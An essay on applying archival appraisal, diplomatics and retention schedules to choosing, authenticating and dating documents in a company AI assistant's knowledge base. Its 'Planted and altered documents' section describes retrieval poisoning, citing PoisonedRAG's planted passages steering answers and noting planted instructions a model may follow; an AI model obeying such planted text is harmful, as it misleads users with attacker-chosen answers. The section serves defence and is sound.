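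Critics replied that this just moves the value judgement to another level. Luciana Duranti, an archival theorist, argued that the method assumes a good source has good contents. Terry Eastwood asked what an office's importance should be judged against. That question is very hard for a national archive to answer, because it has to represent a whole society. A company planning an AI assistant can answer it more easily, because it can say what the assistant is for.

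Macroappraisal may therefore suit knowledge bases better than it suits the archives it came from. If the assistant is to answer staff questions about leave, pay and expenses, the company lists the functions that set those rules and admits their records. It can exclude all records of misconduct investigations without opening any of them. This saves a lot of reading, since a department with a million documents may have only about forty functions.

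Duranti's objection still applies, because the function that produces the approved leave policy also produces its drafts. The organisation therefore also has to consider the kinds of document within each function.

### How to carry out an appraisal

Jo and Gebru (2019) wanted builders of AI training data to learn from archives. *Lessons from Archives* describes a procedure for selecting documents, based on interviews with archivists at the Hoover Archives in Stanford, California. Committees first write a mission statement about which topics the archive covers, then a collection policy that spells out what it collects, what it doesn't and where to look. Professional curators next appraise each group of sources for its fit with the mission, rarity, authentic origin and value to future generations. Finally, staff go through the folders or documents, index them, and discard some as irrelevant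 or too private.

A company can work in the same order. Its mission statement might read, "This assistant answers employees' questions about the employment rules in force today." That statement alone excludes many documents, including every rule no longer in force.

The next step is an inventory of record series, which are groups of records that come from the same activity and are kept together, such as all the grievance files or all the approved policies. In Reed Smith's podcast *Getting your data AI-ready* (November 2026), Kristen Pologruto explains that an inventory usually lists each type of record with a short description, its place on the retention schedule, its storage location, its level of confidentiality and any personal data it contains. Someone in each department compiles the list, and the organisation often reviews it once a year. Her colleague Anthony Diana says clients often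 tell him they have no idea where their data is. He suggests that others treat all 17 versions of a contract as records. An inventory should identify the official copy.

Each series then needs an owner and a function. Schellenberg says an archivist should find out which office makes the decisions, which offices carry them out and which only receive copies. He cites a rule by H. O. Meissner, a Prussian archivist, that files of general policy belong with the office where they originated. Under that rule, the assistant should read the leave policy from the personnel department's folder and ignore the copy on the Leeds branch's drive, which may be three years old.

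The owner next judges the series' value and risk for the stated purpose. She estimates how many of the expected questions it would help answer, and whether another series would answer them better. She also considers what could happen if the wrong person read it or if someone acted on outdated information in it. Provenance matters too, because a useful document of unknown origin may not be genuine. Schellenberg warned that standards of value can never be exact and advised archivists to apply them with moderation and common sense. Two careful people may therefore disagree about a series, which is another reason to record who decided and why.

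The written decision should cover the record series the organisation excluded as well as those it included. Archives keep such records, and Jo and Gebru recommend that dataset builders do the same. If an employee complains that the assistant missed an agreement with her union, the organisation can check whether someone deliberately excluded the agreement, and why, or whether nobody ever listed it.

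When an administrator connects every file store to an AI system by default, without appraising the documents, what the system can read depends on where people happened to save things. Jo and Gebru call this style of collection "laissez-faire", and the archivists' style "interventionist". The default may take an afternoon to set up, whereas appraising one department's documents could easily take weeks. But under the default, nobody can explain why a given file was available, because nobody decided that it should be.

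### Six series in a personnel department

Suppose a company of 800 people is building the employment-rules assistant described above. The head of personnel and a records manager inventory the department's files and make decisions about six series.

| Series | Decision | Reason | Access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | Admit the approved version | They answer most of the expected questions, and the department stands behind the wording | All staff |
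| Superseded policies | Keep, but only in a separate collection | Nobody should follow them now, but they show which rule applied to an old claim | Personnel officers working on past cases |
| Drafts | Exclude | Nobody approved them, and they look almost exactly like the real policy | Authors and reviewers, outside the AI system |
| Duplicates | Exclude all but one copy | Extra copies add nothing and go out of date at different times | Same as for the copy that stays |
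| Disciplinary files | Exclude | They answer few general questions and could do serious harm | The assigned case officer, in the case system |
| Chat messages | Exclude, but move decisions to the proper file | Most are trivial or personal, and a few record real decisions | The people in the conversation |

Superseded policies are harder to decide on than current ones because they are little use for most questions, but an officer settling an old claim needs them. Schellenberg gave another reason to keep such records, which is that they explain the change in policy and give it meaning. Keeping them in a separate collection lets the officer search them without giving an outdated figure to a trainee booking a hotel. The officer's tool should also show the dates when each rule applied.

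People need to check that apparent duplicates really are the same. A branch manager's copy of the leave policy might carry a note that warehouse staff can't take leave in December. The note means it isn't an exact copy, so even Jenkinson's exception wouldn't allow an archivist to weed it out automatically. The personnel department should find out whether the December rule is official. If it is, the rule belongs in the approved policy, and if it isn't, someone needs to tell the manager.

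The company excludes disciplinary files even though the department could set permissions on them, because software can fail to apply a restriction, as Copilot did with labelled emails. Such a fault can't expose files in a system that isn't connected to the assistant. Schellenberg observed that most records about individuals matter to researchers only in the aggregate, so the company could still admit a yearly summary of how many cases it handled and how long they took. The summary should cover the whole company, because even a number may identify somebody in a team of five.

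A blanket rule does the most damage when it is applied to chat messages. A director may agree to an exception to the travel policy in a one-line message in the middle of casual conversation. Schellenberg noticed the same problem with paper records. He observed that policies tend to arise from particular transactions, so officials file them among papers of no lasting importance, and they become harder to find over time. The company is most likely to find the decision later if the director copies it into the policy file that week. Software that classifies messages automatically might catch some of the decisions she forgets to copy.

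### Lessons from the filtering of training data

Most writing that applies appraisal to AI concerns training data, not knowledge bases. Jo and Gebru tried out their proposals on WebText, the collection OpenAI used to train GPT-2. OpenAI gathered 8 million documents, about 40 gigabytes of text, by following links from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. It blocked some sexually explicit or offensive forums and removed Wikipedia pages, but did little other selection. Reddit's American users were more likely than average to be young, male and urban, so the links reflected their interests.

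Jo and Gebru drafted a mission statement for OpenAI's WebText dataset that plainly described how OpenAI had collected it and what it was for, and another for a companion dataset of English from Americans who write little online. They didn't conclude that OpenAI should have discarded WebText. Their main complaint was that its builders had chosen documents for convenience without stating the consequences. The same complaint applies to a company that connects its AI assistant to whichever drives are easiest to connect. If head office uses the shared drive and the warehouse keeps its procedures on paper, the assistant will have far more information about head office than about the warehouse.

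Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024), in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, argue that AI developers already practise appraisal whenever they filter training text, although they usually treat it as a technical chore. They compare four datasets. Two are in English: WebText's builders used a blocklist to deal with offensive language, while the Pile's builders mostly documented it and left it in. The builders of ROOTS, which covers 59 languages, removed documents with a high proportion of flagged words, and Dolma's builders wrote separate filters for different sources. These differences come from judgements about what a model should learn and whose language counts as acceptable.

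A crude filter can select documents badly. The creators of C4, a popular dataset taken from the web, removed every document that contained any word on a list of "bad words". Desai and colleagues recount that later researchers found the rule failed to remove harmful text and disproportionately removed text that mentioned sexual minorities and text in African American English. Filters that define quality as resemblance to sources such as Wikipedia have been similarly unfair to writers from poorer, less educated and rural areas.

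Keyword rules are also unreliable for personnel files. A rule that excludes every file containing the word "disciplinary" would remove the disciplinary procedure, which all employees should be able to read, but let through a manager's note that says "Had a word with Tom about Friday." Choosing by record series avoids both errors, because the procedure and the notes come from different activities and so belong to different series, regardless of their wording.

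Other parts of the comparison don't apply to knowledge bases. Desai and colleagues are mainly concerned with whose culture and language a model absorbs, which is rarely an issue with a company's travel rules. Dataset builders also struggle to take back what they have released. The makers of the Pile withdrew it after a copyright complaint, yet people still use it. A company can remove a document from its own knowledge base, although removing every trace of it is harder. A single poor document probably matters more in a knowledge base than in training data. In training it is one of millions, but a retriever may select it as one of only five passages the model uses to write an answer.

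### The case for admitting everything

Some people would skip appraisal and let the AI system select from all the files. A retriever already ranks passages by how closely they match a question, so an old lunch menu does no harm if nobody asks about lunch. A capable model can also take dates into account, and an AI agent can open two versions of a policy and compare them. On this view, selecting files by hand repeats work that the software does better, and it becomes less necessary each year as models improve.

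Nobody can foresee every question an assistant will be asked. Schellenberg quotes the historian Justin H. Smith, who wrote that "one investigator's 'rubbish' may be precious to another". An old chat thread may be the only explanation of why the company stopped paying for parking. Training experiments give some indirect support for including more documents. For *A Pretrainer’s Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024) trained 28 models on differently selected text and found that mixing varied sources, such as books and web pages, helped. Filtering for quality and toxic language involved a trade-off between performance on standard tests and the risk of toxic output, and the effects were hard to predict. But those models learned general abilities from their text, whereas an assistant needs one correct rule, so the results are weak evidence about whether it should read old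 drafts.

A document can be relevant without being authoritative. Suppose the newest file in the folder is a 2027 travel policy with a hotel limit of £170, which the board rejected last week. Even a careful model will choose the wrong policy if it favours the latest version. It could avoid the mistake if it also read the board's minutes, which is a reason to include them, but not if the board rejected the policy in a phone call. Better models will make better use of the evidence in the files, but someone still has to put it there. Relevance also doesn't determine who may see a document. The most relevant document for the question "What does my manager earn?" is the manager's payslip, which the person asking may not be allowed to see.

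Schellenberg's answer to Smith is less useful here. He argued that judiciously destroying records served scholars, because storage was expensive and worthless papers would make the good ones hard to find. Storage is now cheap, and software can search large collections without fatigue. However, Smith's objection is also weaker here, because the company keeps the old chat thread and a person can still look for it.

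But she has to know that it exists, and an assistant that answers only from admitted files gives her no hint. The company can reduce this problem by giving the assistant a list of the excluded series and their owners. If she asked about parking, the assistant could reply that the current policies don't explain the change and that the facilities manager keeps older correspondence.

Selection also has a bias that the Golden Rule won't correct. Schellenberg considered agencies' periodic reports an inadequate record because they contained little that was unfavourable to the agency. An assistant limited to approved documents will similarly describe how the company is supposed to work. If managers routinely refuse leave that the policy allows, the grievance files might show it, but the policy won't. Employees asking about their leave entitlement don't need those files, but an internal auditor does,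 so she needs a wider collection with its own mission statement and much tighter access.

A company can partly test how much selection helps an ordinary assistant. It could run a hundred real questions against both the selected files and everything the person asking may already open, then have the policy owners mark the answers without knowing which collection produced them. If the larger collection does better, the company should admit more series. Questions that neither collection can answer may point to a policy that the department still needs to write, just as Schellenberg found that archivists often look for an important record and discover that nobody ever made it.

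## How can one tell whether a document in the knowledge base is genuine?

Even when a company chooses the right series of documents for its AI assistant, some files may not be what they appear to be. The travel policy in the personnel folder, for example, may be a draft saved under the final name or a copy that a branch manager edited. A person who opens the file can look for a signature, a date and a version number, but an AI system usually works from a passage that contains none of them.

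Scholars have tested documents for more than three centuries in a field called diplomatics. The word, like "diplomacy", goes back to the Greek *diploma*, which meant something folded and later an official deed.

### From royal charters to office files

In the ancient world, people accepted a document as authentic if it came from the right place, such as a temple or a public archive. Forgers therefore began to deposit their work there, as Duranti recounts in *Diplomatics* (1989). Similarly, staff today trust a policy because they found it in the policy folder.

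In 1675 the Jesuit scholar Daniel van Papenbroeck published general rules for testing old parchments. He applied them to a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I and wrongly declared it a forgery, which discredited a whole class of royal charters, most of them in the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine who had belonged to that monastery, answered in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*. He examined the material, ink, script, wording, punctuation and seals of about two hundred documents and worked out what a genuine document of a given time and place looked like. Other scholars could then compare a doubtful charter with that pattern.

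Duranti defines diplomatics as the study of how documents come about, what form they take, how they reach us, and how they relate to their makers and to the facts in them. She argued that the method never depended on parchment. She also leads InterPARES, an international research project on trustworthy digital records that has run since 1998.

Digital files arguably need the method more than paper did. Duranti (2002) argued that one cannot presume that an electronic record is authentic just because an organisation kept and relied on it, since such records are easy to change and are most at risk when they move between systems. Loading a document into a vector index is such a move. InterPARES calls for controls over every action that affects how a record is stored or presented, which would include splitting a document into chunks and passing them to a language model.

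### What the analysis examines

Suppose the company's board votes on 12 January 2026 to raise the hotel limit from £140 to £150, starting on 1 February. A finance analyst writes the new travel policy, and an assistant emails it to all staff on 20 January.

The analysis begins with the act the document records, here the board's vote. In the nineteenth century, Julius Ficker noticed charters whose dates did not fit the places where rulers had supposedly issued them, and concluded that an act and its documentation can happen at different times. The travel policy has three dates for the same reason. An AI system that treated the email's date as the start of the new limit would give the wrong limit to anyone travelling in the last week of January.

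InterPARES's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) distinguishes the author, who has the authority to issue the record, from the writer, who composes it, and the originator, whose account it comes from. In the example, the board is the author, the analyst is the writer, the assistant is the originator and the staff are the addressees. A word processor typically stores one name as "author", usually that of the person who created the file, who may have had no authority to set a hotel limit.

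The document's form is both physical and intellectual. Physical form includes the layout, any seal and notes added later. Duranti (1991), in *Diplomatics*, considers these annotations the most relevant physical element of modern documents because they show how a document moved through an office. They include a date of receipt, the word "Urgent" and the classification number that ties a document to its file. Intellectual form is the arrangement of the contents. Medieval charters open with the protocol, which names the persons involved. The text follows and contains the action, and the eschatocol closes the document with the date, signatures and other validation. The company's policy has a similar structure, with a title block at the top, the rules in the middle and an approval box at the end, though modern documents usually put the date near the top.

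The procedure is the series of steps that produced the document. The finance department commented on a draft, the secretary put the policy on the agenda, and the board voted. Each step leaves traces in other documents. Those documents, the previous policy and the email to staff all share an archival bond with the new policy because they come from the same activity. A forger can easily copy a letterhead, but inserting a matching item into last month's agenda and minutes is much harder.

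InterPARES turned this analysis into two levels of checking. An archive may presume that a record is authentic if the organisation that made it attached these identifying details, controlled who could change it, guarded against loss and named one copy as authoritative. The more of InterPARES's eight requirements the organisation meets, the stronger the presumption. If it is weak, someone has to verify the record by comparing it with copies held elsewhere, a register of correspondence or the system's audit trail.

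The researchers also tested their model of a record on working systems. MacNeil (2004), in *Contemporary Archival Diplomatics as a Method of Inquiry*, reports that only 12 of the 22 systems they analysed contained records in the diplomatic sense. In most of the 12, nothing explicitly linked a record to the others in the same action. Many of the systems were databases whose contents kept changing, and there the analysis could list what seemed to be missing but could not describe new ways of making records. The team also gave up trying to classify electronic records by the evidence of authenticity each type needed. The tests took place between 1999 and 2001, but the contents of an AI knowledge base also keep changing, so diplomatics is better suited to checking the documents that go into it than to describing the whole system.

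### Genuine documents that are false

Duranti gives the example of a birth certificate with the wrong date of birth, which is still genuine because the registrar issued it properly. Some medieval forgeries, by contrast, contained true information. When a fire destroyed a landowner's charters, he might lose the rights they proved, so he had new ones made with the same contents and counterfeit seals.

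Suppose the company secretary mistypes the new limit in the board minutes as £510. The minutes are authentic, because they are what they appear to be and nobody has altered them. Most people would also call them reliable, since someone who attended the meeting wrote them the same afternoon in the usual way. But a reliable record can still contain a mistake, and an assistant that reads the minutes will report £510. Someone has to compare the minutes with the policy to catch the error.

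Archivists use the word "accurate" differently from other people. In *Trusted Data Forever*, a paper from the InterPARES project, Frontoni, Paolanti and colleagues call a record accurate if the data in it are unchanged and unchangeable. By that definition, the minutes with the £510 mistake are accurate. If scanning software misreads a correct £150 as £180, the resulting text is inaccurate in both the archival and the everyday sense, though the paper original is still accurate. A records manager who assures an AI team that the files are accurate may therefore not be promising that their contents are correct.

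### What a chunk loses

Software that splits the 2026 policy into chunks for a vector index might produce "The limit for a hotel outside London is £150 a night, including breakfast." The 2027 policy that the board rejected would produce the same sentence with £170 instead. Neither chunk shows which limit the board approved.

In the terms of diplomatics, the software has kept a piece of the text and discarded the protocol (the opening section) and the eschatocol (the closing section). Duranti observes that the text is usually the most important part of a document for lawyers and historians, but is no more useful to a diplomatist than the other parts.

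| What the analysis examines | In the signed policy | In the chunk | Metadata that would restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Board vote of 12 January | Nothing | Name of the decision, and a link to the minutes |
| Persons | Board, analyst, staff | Nothing | Author, writer, originator, addressee |
| Dates | Approved, sent, in force | Nothing | Each date in its own field |
| Form | Title, version 4, signature, page layout | One sentence | Title, version, heading above the passage, result of the signature check |
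| Procedure | Review and approval box | Nothing | Status (draft, approved, rejected) and the office responsible |
| Archival bond | File code in the footer | Nothing | File code, and identifiers of the previous version and any attachments |

The company doesn't have to copy all this into every chunk. InterPARES asks for an unbreakable link between a record and these details, but it considers the link conceptual. The link can therefore take different technical forms. Each chunk could carry the identifier of its source document, and the system could look up the rest in a register when it retrieves the chunk. It would then give the language model the sentence together with "Travel policy, version 4, approved by the board, in force from 1 February 2026".

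A chunk with such a link can be an acceptable copy. InterPARES recognises "simple copies", which reproduce only a record's content, and accepts them as authentic if the record's official keeper vouches for them. The keeper should also document what a copy leaves out and let users see that documentation. How much a copy can leave out depends on the record. An email can lose its original appearance as long as the author, addressee, receivers, date and content are clear, but a map needs its colours and layout. By the same reasoning, the sentence about hotels loses little when cut from its document, but a "£150" cell from a table of rates by city is useless without its row and column headings.

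*Quid est VERITAS?* (2026), a project on digitising historical sources, shows that labelling chunks is practical. The project built a RAG system on the *Storia di Milano*, a history of Milan. Its software labelled each of the 1,688 pages with its date and its place in the structure, then split the text at the chronicle's own year markers and chapters. This was easier than the task most companies face, because a chronicle is already in date order and has no rejected drafts stored alongside it.

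The labels can also be wrong. If the analyst saves the rejected policy in the "Approved" folder and the software sets each document's status from its folder, every chunk of the policy will be labeled as approved. The company can avoid this by taking the status from the register that the board secretary fills in after each meeting.

### What hashes, signatures and content credentials prove

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing even one comma in the file almost certainly produces a different hash. A company that stores the hash of a policy on the day it approves the policy can compute the hash again later. If the two hashes match, the file is the same.

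A hash verifies only the exact file it was computed from, so the hash of a signed PDF can't confirm a chunk of text extracted from it. The company would also need a hash of the extracted text and the positions where each chunk begins and ends. An auditor could then check both hashes, cut the same characters from the text and compare them with what the model received. Somebody would still have to compare the text with the PDF once, because the text's hash would match even if the extraction had misread a figure such as £180.

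A digital signature combines a document's hash with the signer's secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. In her 2022 lecture, *Why a world gone digital needs archival theory more than ever before?*, Duranti compares the signature to a seal, because the record is complete without it. Signatures protect documents well in transit but badly over time, because their certificates expire and the signature is lost when the document is converted to a new format. She proposes that the recipient check the signature on arrival, remove it, and record the check and its date in the metadata. An organisation could do the same when it admits a document to a knowledge base.

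Registering a document on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers hold and nobody can edit unnoticed, doesn't prove that the document is genuine, though some people hope it will. Duranti points out that someone could register the hash of a forgery. The ledger also loses the archival bond, the connection between records of the same activity, because it lists hashes in order of arrival.

Content credentials are a newer method from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body. A credential is a signed set of statements about where a file came from, what tools people used on it and whether AI was involved. Under C2PA's guidance, it must state whether the maker created the file from scratch or opened an existing one. C2PA (2025) warns that this history can be incomplete, because someone may edit a file without recording the change. A successful check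 shows that the credential is well formed, nobody has tampered with it and a trusted party signed it. C2PA says the check doesn't show that the statements are true.

Most credentials so far are in images and video, but methods for text exist. The PyPI page for a software library, *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, describes hiding the credential in invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. Those characters may well be lost when text is cleaned before chunking, and a credential for a whole document would be of doubtful use for one sentence from it.

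Murray's *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a white paper that urges libraries, archives and museums to keep their digital collections verifiable from creation to access, especially where AI has affected them. The security of C2PA, a technical standard for recording the origin and edit history of digital files, is in dispute. Rubin Lake's *Digital Provenance Valuta*, a secondary summary, cites a formal analysis that found that the current C2PA specifications fail to meet their own security goals.

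Even if these tools worked perfectly, they would accept the rejected 2027 policy, because a real analyst wrote, signed and saved it, and nobody has changed it since. It lacks only the board's approval, as the minutes show. The archival bond connects the policy to those minutes, so it can reveal the missing approval when cryptography can't, although a company could use cryptography to protect the minutes.

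### Summaries that come back as sources

Suppose an AI assistant summarises the meeting at which the board rejected the £170 limit, and writes that the board "discussed raising the hotel limit to £170". A manager saves the summary in the shared folder, and the system indexes it. An employee then asks about the new hotel limit. The summary is shorter than the minutes and closer in wording to her question, so the retriever may well rank it higher, and the model answers that the limit is going up to £170. If she saves that answer too, the folder will contain two documents that look like independent sources, although the second is based on the first.

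The summary is genuine in one sense, because an AI system did produce it that day, but it misleads anyone who takes it for the minutes. The most useful part of the analysis here is identifying the persons involved. Duranti (2025), in *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, explains that under existing legal frameworks an AI system can't be the responsible author of a document, because it isn't a legal person. An AI summary that nobody has approved therefore has no author in the diplomatic sense, and an organisation can treat it like any other draft.

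AI-written text, such as a summary, should therefore stay out of the knowledge base until a named person with authority over the subject adopts it and becomes its author. The register should also link the text to its source and record which system produced it (archivists call this kind of documentation paradata). The rule's weakness is that approving a summary takes a second while checking it takes ten minutes, so a manager with thirty in her queue will probably approve some of them unread.

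A more robust design uses summaries only to find passages. The retriever searches the summaries, which are often easier to match with a question, but the system gives the model only the passage behind the best match. An error in a summary could still lead the system to the wrong passage, but the error wouldn't reach the answer. The organisation may have to keep the summary as a record, as NARA's guidance on AI outputs suggests, but it can do so without giving the summary to the assistant.

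### Planted and altered documents

An attacker can plant a document in a knowledge base much as forgers deposited their work in ancient archives. She doesn't need to break into the AI system if she can get the document into a place that the system searches, such as a public web page, a shared drive or an inbox.

A small amount of planted text can be enough to change a system's answers. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues added five planted passages for each targeted question to collections of millions of texts. The systems then gave the answer the researchers had chosen about 90% of the time. The experiment used general-knowledge questions and the models available at the time, and a newer model may be less likely to accept a passage that contradicts the rest. But the result shows that a collection's size offers little protection. The model reads only the handful of passages that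 the retriever selects, so the attacker has to outrank only the few genuine passages on one topic. Planted text can also include instructions that the model may follow as if they came from the user.

InterPARES's requirements on access and authoritative copies are more useful than checking a document's appearance, which helps little because a forger can reproduce a letterhead and an official style. A company can admit only documents listed in a register that only records staff can edit. It can also store the authoritative copy of each policy where ordinary editors can't change it, and compare its hash with that of the staff wiki's copy every night. If someone changes £150 to £250 on the wiki, the mismatch will show up the next morning. These controls don't stop a dishonest member of the records staff. They also don't suit an assistant that has to read incoming letters and supplier emails,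 which outsiders write. The company could label those as unverified and have the assistant attribute their contents to the sender.

Papenbroeck's mistake shows the danger of the opposite error, rejecting genuine documents. Many genuine documents from the 1990s have no file code, signature or register entry. If the company's software classes them all as fakes, the assistant will lose a good deal of true information. "Unverified" is the better label for these too, and someone can check the important ones against other copies.

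A forgery may also be a record that the company has to keep. Duranti explains that archival science, unlike diplomatics, judges a record in relation to the organisation that made or received it and relied on it in ordinary business. If the accounts office receives a fake invoice and pays it, the invoice is an authentic part of the company's files, and an auditor investigating the fraud will need it. The company should therefore keep the invoice, but mark it as forged and restrict it to the investigators, so that an assistant answering questions about what the company owes does not treat it as evidence of a debt.

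### Authentic to whom?

Many archival scholars argue that authenticity is always partial and political, rather than a neutral property that an expert can detect, because people with power decide which documents to make and keep. Verne Harris, who wrote about the government archives of apartheid South Africa, described the surviving record as a sliver of what happened, after officials had destroyed some documents and archivists had selected among the rest. Tom Nesmith, a Canadian archival scholar, used a fur trader's journal from 1802 and 1803 to broaden the idea of provenance. The trader had married an Aboriginal woman and wrote the journal on birchbark, a practice of Aboriginal communities. For Nesmith, its provenance includes that whole society, along with the family that kept the journal and the editors who published it.

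In AI, this criticism applies to efforts to trace each text in a dataset to a single creator, usually the copyright holder. Such efforts leave out other people who shaped the data, including those it describes and the workers who labelled it. On this view, even with better metadata, someone still has to interpret where a document came from and whose account it gives.

Suppose a manager writes in the notes of a grievance meeting that the employee "accepted the outcome", but the employee remembers agreeing to nothing. The notes are genuine even if the employee is right, and an AI assistant for personnel officers will repeat them as the official account.

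A defender of classical diplomatics could reply that its claims are narrower than its critics suppose. Duranti separates the question of whether a document is genuine from the question of whether its contents are true, so she can call the notes genuine and still doubt them. This separation helps the employee, who has to establish that the manager wrote the notes, and when, before she can challenge them. If he rewrote them after she complained, the date of that change may be her best evidence. MacNeil adds that modern archival diplomatics is more modest than its nineteenth-century predecessor, whose practitioners hoped to lay the foundations for the one true history.

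This reply rebuts the charge that diplomatics confuses genuineness with truth, but it leaves the choice of metadata open to criticism. InterPARES's list of persons includes the author, writer, originator and addressee, but not the person the record is about. A company can add a field for that person. It can also file the employee's own statement with the manager's notes and require the assistant to retrieve both. The archival bond, a classical idea, would then serve the critics' purpose.

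Another criticism, made by Finn and Khosrowi in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, is that AI assistants blur the line between finding a source and interpreting it. The European Parliament's archive invites users to "chat directly" with its documents, and one of its suggested questions is "What was the Maastricht Treaty?" Answering that well takes a historian's judgement about which sources matter and how far to trust them. NARA's pilot assistant called itself an "Expert Archivist", which dismayed some of the archive's staff. Finn and Khosrowi see value in searching an archive by theme, and they credit some assistants with flagging possible bias in their sources. But they worry that users will mistake a machine's reading of a few digitised papers for the past itself, and they doubt that disclaimers do much to prevent this.

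Classical diplomatists would largely agree. To them an AI's answer is a new document, with its own date, form and process of creation, and it isn't authentic just because the records it draws on are. They would probably ask for citations. *ArchiveLens* (2026), a system for exploring historical maps, instructs its language model to follow every factual claim with the identifier of the map sheet behind it, such as page 28 of volume 11 for Chicago in 1950. According to the paper, this makes every piece of information traceable to the original file. The citation does lead the reader to a sheet if the model gives the right identifier, but someone still has to check that the sheet supports the claim.

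Citations also only partly answer Finn and Khosrowi's objection, because a reader who checks every cited source still can't see which ones the system left out. This hardly matters for the hotel limit, where one approved sentence answers the question, but it matters a great deal if an employee asks why the company closed its Leeds branch. For questions like that, the assistant could show her the minutes, the letters and the staff's objections, each with its author and date, and let her draw her own conclusion.

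## How could a retention schedule keep outdated documents out of answers?

After the board raises the hotel limit from £140 to £150, the 2019 travel policy is still an authentic record that the company has good reasons to keep. A retention schedule can help keep it out of the AI assistant's answers because, for policies, the schedule already depends on the date a newer version took over. Records managers use that date to work out when to destroy the old version, and a search system could use it to stop quoting that version.

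### What a schedule entry contains

Suppose the company's schedule has this entry for its policies:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record class | Approved staff policies, all versions |
| Starting event | A new version takes effect, or the company withdraws the policy |
| Retention period | Seven years |
| Final action | Destroy |
| Legal authority | Limitation Act 1980, which generally allows six years to sue for breach of contract in England and Wales, plus a year for claims that reach the company late |

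The legal authority is the law, or sometimes the business need, that justifies the retention period. If Parliament changed the time limit for contract claims, the records manager could find all the entries that cite the relevant Act and revise them together. The company can also cite the authority if asked why it destroyed a document.

The starting event matters as much as the length of the period. If the seven years ran from 1 April 2019, when the 2019 policy took effect, the policy would be due for destruction on 1 April 2026, only two months after the company stopped using it. A policy that lasted eight years would be due for destruction while staff were still following it. Counting from the date a policy is replaced avoids both problems, but somebody has to record the replacement. Otherwise the period never starts, and the old version stays in the folder indefinitely and looks current.

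### One policy, replaced twice

The basic calculation is:

*disposition date = date of the starting event + retention period*

Suppose the 2026 policy gives way in turn to a third version, with a limit of £165.

| Policy | Hotel limit | In force from | Replaced on | Destruction due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | £140 | 1 April 2019 | 1 February 2026 | 1 February 2033 |
| 2026 | £150 | 1 February 2026 | 1 April 2028 | 1 April 2035 |
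| 2028 | £165 | 1 April 2028 | Not yet | No date yet |

The 2028 policy has no destruction date because nothing has replaced it. From April 2028 until February 2033 the company holds all three.

A legal hold adds a condition:

*disposition date = the later of (starting event + retention period) and (end of the last hold)*

In December 2031 a former employee sues over a hotel bill that the company refused to pay in January 2026. The company's lawyers place a hold on the 2019 policy, her expense claim and the emails about it. They lift the hold when the case settles on 14 June 2034. The 2019 policy was due for destruction on 1 February 2033, so the hold has delayed it by about sixteen months, but the seven years do not start again. The 2026 policy keeps its original destruction date because no hold covers it.

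An organisation's duty to preserve evidence usually begins as soon as it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Lawyers decide which people, subjects and dates the legal hold covers. They tell those people in writing not to delete anything relevant, and have the IT department switch off automatic deletion for the affected files and mailboxes. A hold can last for years, so careful organisations send reminders and add new staff to the list. When the matter ends, the lawyers release the hold in writing and the retention schedule applies again. Several holds can cover one document, so the formula uses the end of the last one. US federal courts can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it. A hold can conflict with a person's right to have data erased.

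A hold only stops destruction. It gives the company no reason to let the assistant quote the 2019 policy in everyday answers.

### A second date

A company that relied on the destruction date to remove outdated documents from the assistant's sources would leave the wrong limit there until 2033.

The schedule needs a second date for each document, after which the assistant may no longer use it to answer ordinary questions, although the company still has it. For a policy, this is the day its replacement takes effect. The retention period starts on the same day, so the records manager has to enter only one date.

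Other classes of record need their own rules. An unsuccessful job applicant's file might stop being eligible for use in answers on the day the company fills the post and be destroyed six months later. An accident report may stay useful to safety staff, and therefore eligible, until the day the company destroys it. A records manager could add a column to the schedule for the event that ends eligibility and ask each department to fill it in at the next review.

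### Why similarity search cannot supply the date

*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a policy whose time limit changes from 30 days to 60. As with the two travel policies, the old and new versions match a question about the time limit almost equally well, because the question contains neither number.

Naming the version in the question may not help either. PyTorch, a machine learning library, gained a new setting in version 2.1. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for that setting in version 2.0. The page for 2.0 ranked last of seven because the pages for later versions described the setting and so resembled the question more closely.

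Ranking newer pages higher keeps some outdated documents out of search results, but it can also push out current ones. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured this with *HoH*, a test built from monthly copies of Wikipedia. They identified sentences in which a fact had changed between successive copies and had a language model write a question about each change, with the current answer and the outdated one. They used 10,000 of these questions for testing. Without any preference for newer pages, the search engine's top five results included the outdated document 88% of the time and the current one 87% of the time. When the engine marked down older pages, the outdated document appeared 50% of the time and the current one 70%.

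A page's age is a poor guide to whether it still applies. Xu's system, SmartVector, stores a validity period with each passage and gives any passage outside that period a fixed time score of 0.05. A passage inside its period starts at 1 and loses half its score every 30 days, so a policy that has been in force for more than about 130 days scores lower than an expired one. The company's 2019 policy would have reached that point in its first summer, with more than six years still to run.

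### Turning the dates into a search filter

A retrieval system can store the dates when documents are valid and use them to exclude outdated ones before ranking. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a memory for AI agents that records when each fact became valid, when it stopped being valid, and which fact replaced it. The system keeps old facts, but normal retrieval returns only currently valid ones.

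For the travel policy, the filter would be:

*in force from ≤ date the question is about < replaced on*

A blank "replaced on" field means the policy still applies. The date in the middle is often not today's date. Suppose an employee asks on 20 January 2026 about a hotel for 10 February. The 2019 policy is still in force when she asks, but the 2026 policy will apply when she travels, so the right answer is £150. If she mentions no date, the assistant can assume she means today and say so, ideally noting that the limit rises on 1 February.

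Stuhlmann and colleagues provide the best evidence that filtering by version works. Their system, VersionRAG, puts the versions of each document in order, identifies which version a question concerns and searches only that one. It also stores a list of the changes between versions. An early version of their paper, which Xu and others still quote, reported 90% accuracy for VersionRAG and 58% for plain RAG on the VersionQA test. The current version of the paper replaces those figures with results from two new tests. One has 869 questions about 882 versions of software documents, and the other has 547 questions about 355 versions of five British Acts of Parliament, as amended by later laws.

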